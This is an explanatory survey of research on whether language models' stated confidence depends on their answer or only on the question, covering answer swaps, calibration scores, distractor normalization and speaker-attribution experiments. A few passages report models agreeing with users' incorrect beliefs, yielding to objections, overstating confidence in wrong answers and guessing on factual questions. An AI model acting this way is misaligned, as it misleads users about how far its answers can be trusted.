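# Testing whether an AI's stated confidence depends on its answer or only on the question

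## What a stated confidence can depend on

Stated confidence, which research papers also call verbalized or verbal confidence, is the number or phrase a language model produces when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, the model answers "Canberra", and when the user asks how sure it is, it writes "95%". The model may have learned to write high numbers after any question about capitals, an easy topic, regardless of the answer, though most readers would take the figure as a judgement about "Canberra". The wording of the request could also raise the number, as could presenting the answer as the model's own.

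An experimenter can begin to separate these explanations by replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" and asking for the confidence again. If the stated confidence falls, it is answer-dependent, meaning that it changes when the answer changes and the question does not. If it stays at 95%, it is answer-independent, at least for this pair of answers. Other experiments keep the answer but change who appears to have given it, corrupt the input or the written reasoning, predict the stated confidence from the question alone, or alter the network's internal activations while it runs. Researchers have run most of these experiments on small or mid-sized open models, whose weights anyone can download.

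### How researchers ask for confidence

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) introduced verbalized probability, in which a model states its confidence as a number such as "61%" or in words such as "medium confidence". The method needs only the model's text, so it works on systems whose internal probabilities are not accessible. Scales differ between studies and sometimes within one. *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) used five: letter grades from E to A, whole numbers from 0 to 9, decimals from 0.0 to 1.0, percentages, and the words "low", "medium" and "high".

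When a model states its confidence in words, a reader may take them to mean a lower probability than they do in the model's usage. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models rank probability phrases much as people do but attach higher probabilities to them.

A request can also cover more than one answer. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, compared two such requests with the plain request for an answer and a number. In one, the model gives its two best guesses with a probability for each. In the other, it lists every answer it considers possible, plus "none of the above" for open-ended questions, and gives the entries probabilities that add up to 1.

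Two further measures come from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study of Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. One of them, P(True), is the probability that a model gives to "true" when asked whether a particular answer is right. The prompt contains a question (who was the first president of the United States?), a proposed answer (George Washington) and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The experimenter then measures the probability the model gives to "(A)" as its next piece of text. The model does not have to write a number, so P(True) is related to stated confidence but is not an instance of it. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model usually has no explicit way to distinguish an answer it wrote from one that someone else inserted, and answer swaps exploit this.

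P(IK), short for "I know", is a model's prediction, made before it answers a question, of how likely it is to answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target, so 20 correct answers gave a target of about 0.67. They first had the model write its prediction as a percentage in reply to "With what confidence could you answer this question?" Early experiments showed no major gains from this, so they trained an extra output layer to produce the prediction instead. The prediction depends on whatever is in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18%. P(IK) rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question.

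P(IK) is thus a pre-answer measure, and P(True) a post-answer one. Experimenters can request a written number at either point.

### Routes from the question to the report

A model's stated confidence can depend on three things. The first is its answer, which itself depends on the question. If the model answers "Canberra", something about "Canberra", or about the reasoning that led to it, determines the confidence it reports. The second is question-only signals, meaning anything that can be computed before an answer exists, such as topic, format or apparent difficulty. The third is surface cues, such as the length of the text, the wording of the request or the name of the speaker, which can change the reported confidence without bearing on whether the answer is right.

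The question influences both the answer and the stated confidence, so the two will correlate even when neither directly affects the other. Hard questions lead to more wrong answers, and they can also lead to lower stated confidence. Finding higher confidence on correct answers across a large set of questions therefore does not show whether the confidence depends on the answer or only on the question.

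A confidence that depends only on the question may still reflect what the particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues were concerned that P(IK), a model's predicted probability that it knows the answer, could measure how hard a question is in general instead of whether this model can answer it. To test this, they took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different data, and looked at trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model's P(IK) therefore contains some information about its own knowledge, but the gaps of about 0.06 are small, and the model produces P(IK) without seeing an answer.

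A stated confidence can depend on the answer without depending on any assessment of whether the answer is true. For example, if a model states higher confidence after longer answers, replacing a short answer with a long one will raise the stated confidence. A stated confidence is grounded when it results from an assessment of the answer or of the reasoning behind it.

### The formal distinction

Write q for the question, a for the answer and C for the confidence report. A model does not hold one fixed number for each prompt; it assigns probabilities to all the numbers it might write. P(C | q) is that distribution when only the question is given, and P(C | q, a) is the distribution when the answer is given too. Answer independence is the condition

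P(C | q, a₁) = P(C | q, a₂)

for every pair of answers a₁ and a₂ to the same question. The equation concerns the whole distribution. An experimenter who records only the single most likely number can miss a shift in the probabilities beneath it. Seo and colleagues tested an approximate version on two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters and found that the distribution barely changed between answers.

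A parallel contrast holds for the quantity that a good report ought to estimate. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish the probability of success given only the prompt from the probability that a realized answer is correct, given the prompt, the reasoning trace and the answer. Leaving the trace aside, the two are connected by a sum over possible answers:

P(correct | q) = Σₐ P(a | q) · P(correct | q, a)

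Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" in 18 of 20 attempts and "Sydney" in the other two. Its chance of answering correctly is 0.9, so it should state 90% confidence before it answers. Once it has answered "Sydney", its stated confidence should be close to 0. If it still states 90%, it is giving its chance of success on the question rather than the chance that "Sydney" is correct.

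### Calibration and discrimination

Three scores are the most common in the literature. Let pᵢ be the confidence in answer i, and cᵢ be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures agreement between confidence and accuracy. The researcher sorts n answers into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence, compares average confidence with the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

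ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

A perfect ECE is zero. ECE values from different papers are only loosely comparable because researchers choose their own bins. Kadavath and colleagues used 10 bins with equal numbers of predictions in each, while *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) used 15 bins of equal width.

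The Brier score is the mean squared error, (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ)², and lower is better. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a reporter gets the best expected score only by giving the true probability given the information it has.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance level is 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all leaves it unchanged.

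These scores can depend heavily on how the model is asked for its confidence. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, Wang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.263 and an AUROC of 0.648 for GPT-4.1 with the plain request, compared with 0.136 and 0.760 when the model spread its probability over all the options. *Not One Belief* (2026) compared several measures on the same conversations. Before the user pushed back, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.564, while P(True), the likelihood of the answer and a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) were all near 0.85. After the user tried to persuade the model, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.729 and that of likelihood fell to 0.630. A low score for stated confidence therefore does not prove that the model lacks the information, and a high score for P(True) does not show that the confidence a user reads is reliable.

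Stated confidence can also depend on when the model gives it. On mathematics problems, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.500 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it gave its confidence before solving the problem and 0.791 when it gave it afterwards. The gains were smaller for factual recall. The later report may reflect an assessment of the solution, but it could also reflect the problem's difficulty, which a long and halting solution reveals even if the model doesn't check its final answer.

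### A calibrated report that ignores the answer

Stated confidence can score well on all three measures without depending on the answer at all. For example, a model might answer ten easy questions correctly 90% of the time and ten hard ones correctly 30% of the time. With 20 sampled answers per question, the 200 answers to easy questions contain 180 right and 20 wrong, and the 200 answers to hard questions contain 60 right and 140 wrong. A reporter that receives only the question could then output 90% for every easy question and 30% for every hard one.

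Its ECE is 0, since 90% of the answers marked 90% are correct and 30% of those marked 30% are. For the AUROC, pair each of the 240 right answers with each of the 160 wrong ones, which makes 38,400 pairs:

- A right answer to an easy question meets a wrong answer to a hard one in 180 × 140 = 25,200 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence.
- A right answer to a hard question meets a wrong answer to an easy one in 60 × 20 = 1,200 pairs, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence.
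- Both answers come from the same difficulty level in 180 × 20 + 60 × 140 = 12,000 pairs. These are ties and contribute 6,000.

The AUROC is (25,200 + 6,000) / 38,400 = 0.8125. Within any single question, though, it is 0.5, because all 20 answers have the same confidence and every pair is a tie. A reader who saw only the 0.8125 in a results table would conclude that the confidence tracks correctness well.

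A second reporter inspects the answer and ignores how hard the question is. On every question, it passes 81.25% of the right answers and 18.75% of the wrong ones. Over the whole set, it passes 195 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so its calibrated confidence is 195/225, or about 87%, for a pass and 45/175, or about 26%, for a fail. Finlay and colleagues warn of a cruder reporter that always outputs the average accuracy, which the table includes for comparison.

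| Reporter | ECE | Brier score | AUROC, all answers | AUROC within a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uses only the question: 90% or 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Checks only the answer: 87% or 26% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The usual scores can identify a model that always states the same confidence, but they can't distinguish a model whose confidence depends only on the question from one whose confidence depends on its answer. Telling those two apart requires comparing the confidence stated for different answers to the same question, and many evaluations never collect several answers per question.

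Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, made the same point with success rates of 95% and 5%, then showed that the problem arises in practice by testing nine open models of 2 to 123 billion parameters on four reasoning benchmarks. When the model rated its answer as either 0 or 1, ECE after rescaling was 0.005, the best of four methods, but the right answer outscored a wrong answer to the same question in only 52.2% of pairs, the worst of the four. P(True) had an ECE of 0.030, but the right answer scored higher in 62.3% of pairs. With a written score from 0 to 100, it did so in 56.1%.

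Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found a similar gap in token-level certainty, which summarizes how concentrated a model's probabilities are as it writes. Across five open models and four ways of computing it, certainty always separated questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Although token-level certainty differs from stated confidence, the result makes it plausible that any confidence signal picks up question difficulty more easily than whether a particular answer is right.

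A stated confidence that fails to separate right from wrong answers to the same question may still depend on the answer. A confidence that depends only on the question must score 0.5 on this test, but so will one that changes with the answer in ways unrelated to whether the answer is correct. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to change the answer while keeping the question fixed and see whether the stated confidence changes.

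### Relying on the number

A confidence report that depends only on the question is good enough for some purposes. A company deciding whether to send queries to a cheap model or an expensive one needs to know how often the model succeeds on queries of each kind. Such a report can also flag missing information, since that gap is visible in the question. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models monitor their own performance, gives the example of a clinical system that should refer a case to a doctor when key patient information is missing.

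A stated confidence that depends only on the question doesn't help a user decide whether to accept a particular answer or choose between two conflicting answers to the same question. In the worked example, every wrong answer to an easy question has a stated confidence of 90%, and these are the errors a reader is least likely to check.

Taubenfeld and colleagues had a model answer each question several times, then weighted each answer's vote by the model's confidence in it. With P(True) as the weight, ten answers matched the accuracy of an unweighted vote among 18.6 answers on average, a 46% reduction. Weighting by the 0-or-1 rating alone reduced the number of answers needed by 10%. A score that depended only on the question would not reduce it at all, because every vote would get the same weight.

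Leading models still guess often enough for this to matter. On a test of factual recall, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate, this means that when the model failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time instead of declining or answering in part. The test does not ask for stated confidence, but a confidence report can help a user judge such guesses. If the model knows little about the subject, even a report that depends only on the question can warn the user. But if the model usually gets such questions right and is wrong this time, the report has to depend on the answer to give that warning.

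## Swapping the answer while the question stays the same

In an answer swap, the experimenter replaces the model's own answer with a different one, keeps the question, instructions and confidence scale the same, and asks for the confidence again. For each answer, the experimenter reads the probability the model gives to every score on the scale, which yields a distribution. Only the answer text differs between the prompts, so any gap between the distributions comes from that text.

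Inserting an answer could itself affect the model's confidence. To check this, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters their own answers back. Mean confidence changed by at most 0.022 for any combination of model and dataset, and about 97% of individual scores stayed the same. Larger changes after a swap are therefore unlikely to come from the insertion alone.

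### Comparing whole distributions

Seo and colleagues ran the swap on Google's Gemma-2-9b-it and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers, they sampled 30 answers per question from the model and removed duplicates. For MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, they used the four options that come with each question. They compared every pair of answers to the same question, which gives 6 pairs for a multiple-choice question and up to 435 for a trivia question.

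Their measure of difference was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD. Let P and Q be the distributions over confidence scores for two answers, and let M be their average, (P + Q)/2. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(c) ln[P(c)/M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) ln[Q(c)/M(c)]

where the sums run over all scores c. The JSD is 0 when the two distributions are identical. It reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.693, when no score has any probability under both.

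For both models and all three datasets, the JSD values were concentrated near zero, with a long tail to the right. Seo and colleagues followed earlier work in treating two distributions as similar when their JSD is 0.1 or less, and many pairs fell in that range. They concluded that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer, although the tail means that it does depend on the answer for some pairs.

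A concentration of JSD values near zero does not by itself show that confidence ignores the answer, because two equally doubtful answers should receive similar confidence. If one of n distinct answers is correct, (n − 2)/n of all pairs contain two wrong answers. That is half the pairs for a four-option question and 80% for a question with ten sampled answers. A perfect judge would give every wrong answer near-zero confidence, so many of its JSD values would also be near zero, but its remaining pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, would have values close to ln 2.

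Seo and colleagues also compared correct answers with wrong ones, using letter grades as the scale, and again found little change in the distribution. Histograms showed stated confidence concentrated near the top of the scale for both correct and wrong answers. For these two models, the many pairs in which both answers were wrong therefore do not account for the result.

### What a small divergence can hide

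The threshold of 0.1 is more permissive than it looks. Suppose a model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 9. After one answer, it gives score 9 a probability of 0.9 and score 3 a probability of 0.1. After another answer, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The average distribution M is then 0.75 and 0.25. The two sums in the formula are 0.072 and 0.054, and the JSD is their average, 0.063. This is below the threshold, so the two distributions count as near-identical.

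Seo and colleagues convert a score i to a confidence of i/9, so a score of 9 becomes 1 and a score of 3 becomes 0.33. Weighting each value by its probability gives an expected confidence of 0.93 for the first answer and 0.73 for the second. A user who saw many such reports would notice a drop of 20 percentage points.

JSD also ignores the order of the scores. It treats a move from 9 to 8 exactly like a move from 9 to 0, as a few more invented cases show:

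| Distribution after answer 1 | Distribution after answer 2 | JSD | Expected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (0.90), 3 (0.10) | 9 (0.60), 3 (0.40) | 0.063 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| 9 (0.90), 8 (0.10) | 9 (0.60), 8 (0.40) | 0.063 | 0.99 → 0.96 |
| 9 (0.71), 0 (0.29) | 9 (0.29), 0 (0.71) | 0.091 | 0.71 → 0.29 |
| 9 (1.00) | 8 (1.00) | 0.693 | 1.00 → 0.89 |

In the third row, the model goes from mostly certain to mostly doubtful, but the JSD is still low enough for the two confidence distributions to count as near-identical. In the last row, a trivial change in confidence produces the largest possible JSD. Reporting the change in expected confidence alongside the JSD in a swap test would avoid both problems.

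Another difficulty is that the scores cluster near the top of the scale. Seo and colleagues report each model's accuracy and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Adding the two gives an average confidence of roughly 92% to 94% for both models on all three datasets, although accuracy ranged from 39% to 75%. The highest possible confidence, averaged over their letter and number scales, was 95%. When a model gives nearly every answer the top score, two answers will have similar score distributions regardless of what the model can tell about them.

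The two models' written confidence scores were also nearly uninformative about question difficulty. If the scores had followed difficulty, their AUROC across a whole dataset would have been well above 0.5. Before any retraining, AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.527 for Gemma and 0.562 for Llama, and both models were close to 0.5 on the other two datasets. Consistent with the pile-up, both models reported high confidence almost regardless of the question.

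### Plausible and absurd replacements

Sampled answers and multiple-choice options are both plausible, and Kim and Kang's swaps show how much this matters. They put an answer where the model's guess would go, without saying who had written it, and let the model write only a probability between 0 and 1. The answer was either the dataset's reference answer or another model's wrong answer to the same question. When no such wrong answer existed, they used the reference answer to an unrelated question.

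Over 12,540 pairs, the reference answer received on average only 0.056 more confidence than the plausible wrong one. The two tied in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer scored higher in 22%. Average confidence was 0.821 for reference answers and 0.761 for plausible wrong answers, but only 0.183 for unrelated answers.

Stated confidence in these models therefore depends at least partly on the answer. It falls sharply when the answer is absurd but barely changes when the answer is wrong but plausible. Rejecting an absurd answer may require little knowledge, since anyone can see that "photosynthesis" is not the capital of Australia without knowing what the capital is. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because the models' accuracy was 0.765 on the questions paired with unrelated answers and 0.236 on those paired with plausible wrong answers. Knowing the right answer may have helped the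 models reject the absurd one.

A clear change in confidence after a swap does not necessarily reflect a judgement about truth. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and Kim and Kang supplied two of them for the same question. The models gave the dataset's standard form 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative, twice the gap between right and plausible wrong answers. When Kim and Kang used the alternative form as the correct answer, the wrong answer received 0.019 more confidence than the correct one. The standard form is much closer to how the models phrase their answers, so familiarity may explain part of the difference.

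On questions they had got wrong, the models also gave their own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and slightly more than the correct answer. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, likewise found questions on which replacing a model's confident mistake with the correct answer sharply lowered its confidence.

### Adding up confidence in rival answers

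Comparing a model's confidence in rival answers to the same question is a way to check that confidence without an answer key. At most one of "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" can be the capital of Australia, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. If a model reports 90% confidence when shown each one, the total is 270%.

Totals of this kind are common. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the average total over the four options of an MMLU question ranged from about 135% to 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence and on who appeared to have given the answer. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) sampled 16 answers from Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, to each of 1,500 difficult factual questions. They grouped answers with the same meaning and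 added up the stated confidence across the groups. The total differed from 1 by 5.055 on average, about the gap that would result if the model stated 100% confidence in each of six incompatible answers.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, used this incoherence to correct a model's stated confidence, in a method they call DINCo. They suspect that when a model has little information about a subject, merely including a claim in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it. A model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence both to the claim that he was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990.

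The method first has the model generate an answer and several distractors, meaning alternative answers that it finds plausible. The model then rates each of them in a separate prompt. Separate prompts matter because a model that sees all the candidates together can make its numbers add up to 100% by simple arithmetic. Finally, the confidence in the main answer a₀ is divided by the total:

normalized confidence = f(a₀) / max(1, f(a₀) + Σ wᵢ f(aᵢ))

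Here f is the confidence before correction and aᵢ are the distractors. The weight wᵢ is smaller when a distractor repeats another or does not contradict the main answer, as judged by a small separate language model. If the main answer and two full-weight distractors each receive 0.9, the normalized confidence is 0.9/2.7, or 0.33. If the distractors receive 0.05 each, the total is 1 and the main answer keeps its 0.9.

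Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested their hunch about suggestibility with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, using P(True) as the confidence. The mean and median total confidence across the candidate answers were higher on questions the model had answered wrongly. On many of those questions the total was close to zero, so the model sometimes rejected every candidate, including its own answer. The answer the model was most likely to generate was also the one it rated highest on only 592 of the 1,000 questions. P(True) clearly varied with the answer in this model, but it did not always favour the answer the model would give.

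Normalizing reduced overconfidence. For Qwen3-8B, ECE fell from 0.240 to 0.171 and AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.853. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, ECE fell from 0.547 to 0.164 and AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.729. The full method averages the normalized confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree with the main one. With it, GPT-4.1 reached an ECE of 0.089 and an AUROC of 0.786.

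Those figures are for P(True), and Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that written numbers benefit in a similar way. On SimpleQA, they also compared normalized written numbers with a different baseline, a single prompt that requests several guesses and a probability for each. The normalized numbers were better calibrated for both models, but they ranked answers slightly worse for GPT-4.1 and slightly better for Gemini-2.5-Flash:

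| Model on SimpleQA | ECE, single prompt | ECE, normalized | AUROC, single prompt | AUROC, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.338 | 0.213 | 0.632 | 0.607 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.535 | 0.208 | 0.566 | 0.595 |

These results do not show whether the confidence depends on the answer. If a model gave the same high confidence to each of k distinct answers, the normalized confidence of each would be 1/k. Hard questions tend to have more plausible answers, so this score could separate right answers from wrong ones across a dataset even though it is the same for every answer to a given question. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare the raw confidences within each question.

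### Same meaning, different meaning

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) made such within-question comparisons for ten confidence measures on eleven models. Most were open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters, and the researchers also ran five of the measures on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They assume that a good confidence score should stay the same when only the wording changes, but should change when the meaning does. They also simulated a reporter that uses only question difficulty, like the one in the earlier worked example. It failed the second requirement completely, despite an AUROC of 0.83.

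They sampled ten answers to each question and had GPT-4o group those with the same meaning. Two human checkers approved over 96% of a sample of these groupings. Stability is 1 minus the standard deviation of confidence within the largest group, averaged over questions. For sensitivity, let L be the largest group, S the smallest, and D(X, Y) the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer from X and an answer from Y. Then

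sensitivity = average over questions of |D(L, S) − D(L, L)|

Subtracting D(L, L) is meant to remove the variation found even among equivalent answers. If the confidence never changes, its stability is 1 and its sensitivity is 0.

Stated confidence came close to that extreme. The table gives the range across four question-answering datasets, averaged over models. Its last two columns come from a separate analysis that took one representative answer from each group and checked whether the two answers were either both right or both wrong, or only one was right.

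| Measure | Stability | Sensitivity | Sensitivity, same correctness | Sensitivity, one right and one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.98–1.00 | 0.03–0.08 | 0.084 | 0.089 |
| P(True) | 0.94–0.97 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.231 | 0.347 |
| Likelihood of the answer | 0.92–0.94 | 0.16–0.20 | 0.183 | 0.200 |
| Probe on the answer's last token | 0.89–0.95 | 0.10–0.23 | 0.170 | 0.270 |
| P(IK) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

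P(IK) is a control because the model computes it before any answer exists, and its sensitivity is zero, as expected. The last two columns, which matter most for grounding, show that P(True) changed considerably more when one answer was right and the other wrong. Stated confidence changed by almost the same small amount in both cases, so its slight dependence on the answer had almost nothing to do with whether the answer was correct.

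The sensitivity score has a weakness because it ignores the direction of the change in confidence. In an example from Xia and colleagues, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was asked which type of lens is thicker at its edges than in the middle. It stated a confidence of 0 in "Concave", which is correct, and 1 in "Convex", which is wrong, yet received a perfect sensitivity of 1. Noise also raises the score. In the simulation, a reporter that picked 0 or 1 at random, with odds set by the question's difficulty, reached a sensitivity of 0.18, more than twice the highest figure for stated confidence in the table. Its stability was only 0.72, so the two scores have to be read together. Across models and measures, sensitivity and stability had a strong negative rank correlation of −0.80, meaning that confidence that changed between different answers usually changed between paraphrases too.

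Xia and colleagues also measured robustness, which is computed like stability but across prompts. Stated confidence hardly changed across ten versions of the instruction to answer the question, with a robustness of 0.986. This is unsurprising, since they kept only the prompts that produced equivalent answers, and the later request for confidence was the same each time. When they varied the request for confidence, robustness dropped to 0.913.

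Stated confidence generally became more stable as models got larger, but its sensitivity followed no consistent trend. GPT-4o's stated confidence had a sensitivity of 0.109, which was somewhat better than the average model's but about half of GPT-4o's 0.226 for P(True).

### Frontier models

None of these experiments swapped answers on the leading models of 2026. The strongest models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and the evidence on newer models is indirect.

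*Latent Coherence* (2026) reports a test of seven commercial models on the law of total probability. Under this law, the probability of an event must equal the weighted average of its probability if some fact is true and its probability if the fact is false, with weights set by how likely the fact is. The models gave a probability for the event directly, then again after a prompt told them to suppose that a reliable check had shown whether the fact was true. Two frontier models came within about 2 percentage points of the law on average, so their probabilities evidently respond to the prompt's content in roughly the right proportion. But the test changes the information a model has, not the answer it is rating, so a model could pass it and still give "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same confidence as answers to the same question.

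Some recent models still give confidence scores mostly near the top of the scale. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions as agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol placed almost all its answers between 90 and 100, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely. A swap test on GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore need the model's whole distribution over scores, not only the score it writes. In the condition that buried the evidence, models from six companies gave confidence scores for 167 of their wrong answers, and 72% of those scores were above 80. A provisional re-scoring of which answers were wrong lowered that share to about 50%.

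## Changing the speaker or the wording while the answer stays the same

The converse of an answer swap keeps the question and the answer fixed and varies something that has no bearing on whether the answer is right. The experimenter might change who appears to have given the answer, or reword the request for confidence. If s₁ and s₂ are two versions of such a surface cue, a stated confidence that ignores the cue satisfies

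P(C | q, a, s₁) = P(C | q, a, s₂)

and any gap between the two sides measures the pull of the cue. In ordinary life the speaker can be evidence, since a doctor's answer to a medical question is more likely to be right than a stranger's. In these experiments the researcher chooses the answer and then assigns it a speaker, so the speaker carries no information about correctness.

### The same answer in two speakers' turns

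Chat models receive a conversation with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense used these markers to attribute the same answer to either the model or the user. In the model version, the user asks a multiple-choice question, an answer such as "B" appears as the model's reply, and the user then asks how confident the model is that "your answer" is correct. In the user version, a single user message contains the question and "B", and asks how confident the model is that "the answer" is correct.

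They ran both versions on six open models, using questions from MMLU. Each model rated all four options of every question, one at a time, so it would not have chosen most of the answers it rated. "Own answer" therefore means an answer attributed to the model. They measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which were assigned evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. The table shows the average confidence in the assistant version minus the average in the user version.

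| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.134 | 0.081 | 0.237 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.110 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.164 | 0.195 | 0.416 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.070 | 0.354 | 0.461 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.312 | 0.121 | 0.273 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.158 | 0.321 | 0.198 |
| Average | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.268 |

All 18 gaps were positive and statistically significant, but they varied widely and weren't reliably smaller in larger models. The average gaps were also positive on grade-school mathematics problems, on questions that invite common misconceptions, and on MMLU questions without listed options, where they ranged from 0.075 to 0.196. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the one proprietary model in the study, had gaps of 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222 on MMLU.

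As a remedy that requires no retraining, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose presenting the model's answer as if the user had supplied it, and only then asking for confidence. Average ECE fell from 0.288 to 0.190 for P(True), from 0.608 to 0.429 for percentages and from 0.501 to 0.240 for phrases. The corresponding figures for the base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, were 0.096, 0.393 and 0.340.

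ECE can fall without the model's judgement improving. Average confidence was too high in both versions, since the totals over the four options always exceeded 100%. When confidence is too high almost everywhere, subtracting the same amount from every score reduces ECE by about that amount. For percentages, ECE fell by 0.179 and average confidence by 0.181. For phrases, the reductions were 0.261 and 0.268. A uniform reduction would produce nearly the same figures without making the model any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUROC would show whether the model had improved at this, but the study does not report it.

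### Trust in its own answers or doubt about the user's

The gap could arise because models raise their confidence in their own answers or because they lower it for users' answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues favour the first explanation. They point out that sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users, would raise confidence in the user's answer, whereas models are more confident in their own. On their account, a model implicitly treats an answer it appears to have given as reliable, because it would have answered differently had it not been confident.

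The direction of the gap rules out sycophancy as the main cause, but models may still be more sceptical of a user's answers. The study allows a rough check because the researchers also ran the instruction-tuned models without chat markers, so the answer was not attributed to anyone. Average ECE in those runs was 0.272 for P(True), 0.549 for percentages and 0.453 for phrases. It was only 0.016 to 0.059 higher when the answer came from the assistant, but 0.082 to 0.213 lower when it came from the user. Much of the gap may therefore come from lower confidence in the user's answers. This evidence is only suggestive, since ECE is an indirect measure of confidence and the prompts differ in more than the speaker. A user who supplies an answer and asks whether it is correct sounds like they want it checked, which could make the model more doubtful.

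Models defer to users who express an opinion. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with a user's incorrect belief 63.7% of the time on average, and that the user's claimed expertise made almost no difference. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), Qwen 2.5 32B gave way to a user's objections on 52.3% of all medical diagnosis questions and on 48.9% of those where it had been fully certain. These findings are compatible with the speaker experiment because the user in that experiment supplies an answer but never endorses it.

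*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a related difference in error correction. Models often fail to correct mistakes in their own output that they do correct when the same mistakes come from outside, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Forcing the model to continue with a word that signals a correction reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could find many of these errors. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its work in a separate session, where the work arrives as external input, as in the remedy for overconfidence.

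An answer can be a model's own because the model would have produced it or because the prompt attributes it to the model. Kim and Kang's models favoured their own wrong answers over another model's. Every answer was in the assistant's turn, so attribution cannot explain that preference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues varied the attribution but did not separate the options a model would have chosen from the rest. Varying both factors independently in one experiment would show how much each contributes.

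### Showing or hiding the model's first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, used a baseline that makes the direction of the bias clearer. Their preprint, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, concentrates on Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model first chose between two latitudes for a city. A second message gave it advice attributed to another language model and let it change its choice. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could set both its advice and its stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. They left Gemma's first answer in the conversation in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. Because the model has no memory beyond the text it receives, replacing the answer removes all memory of it, which is impossible with a human participant.

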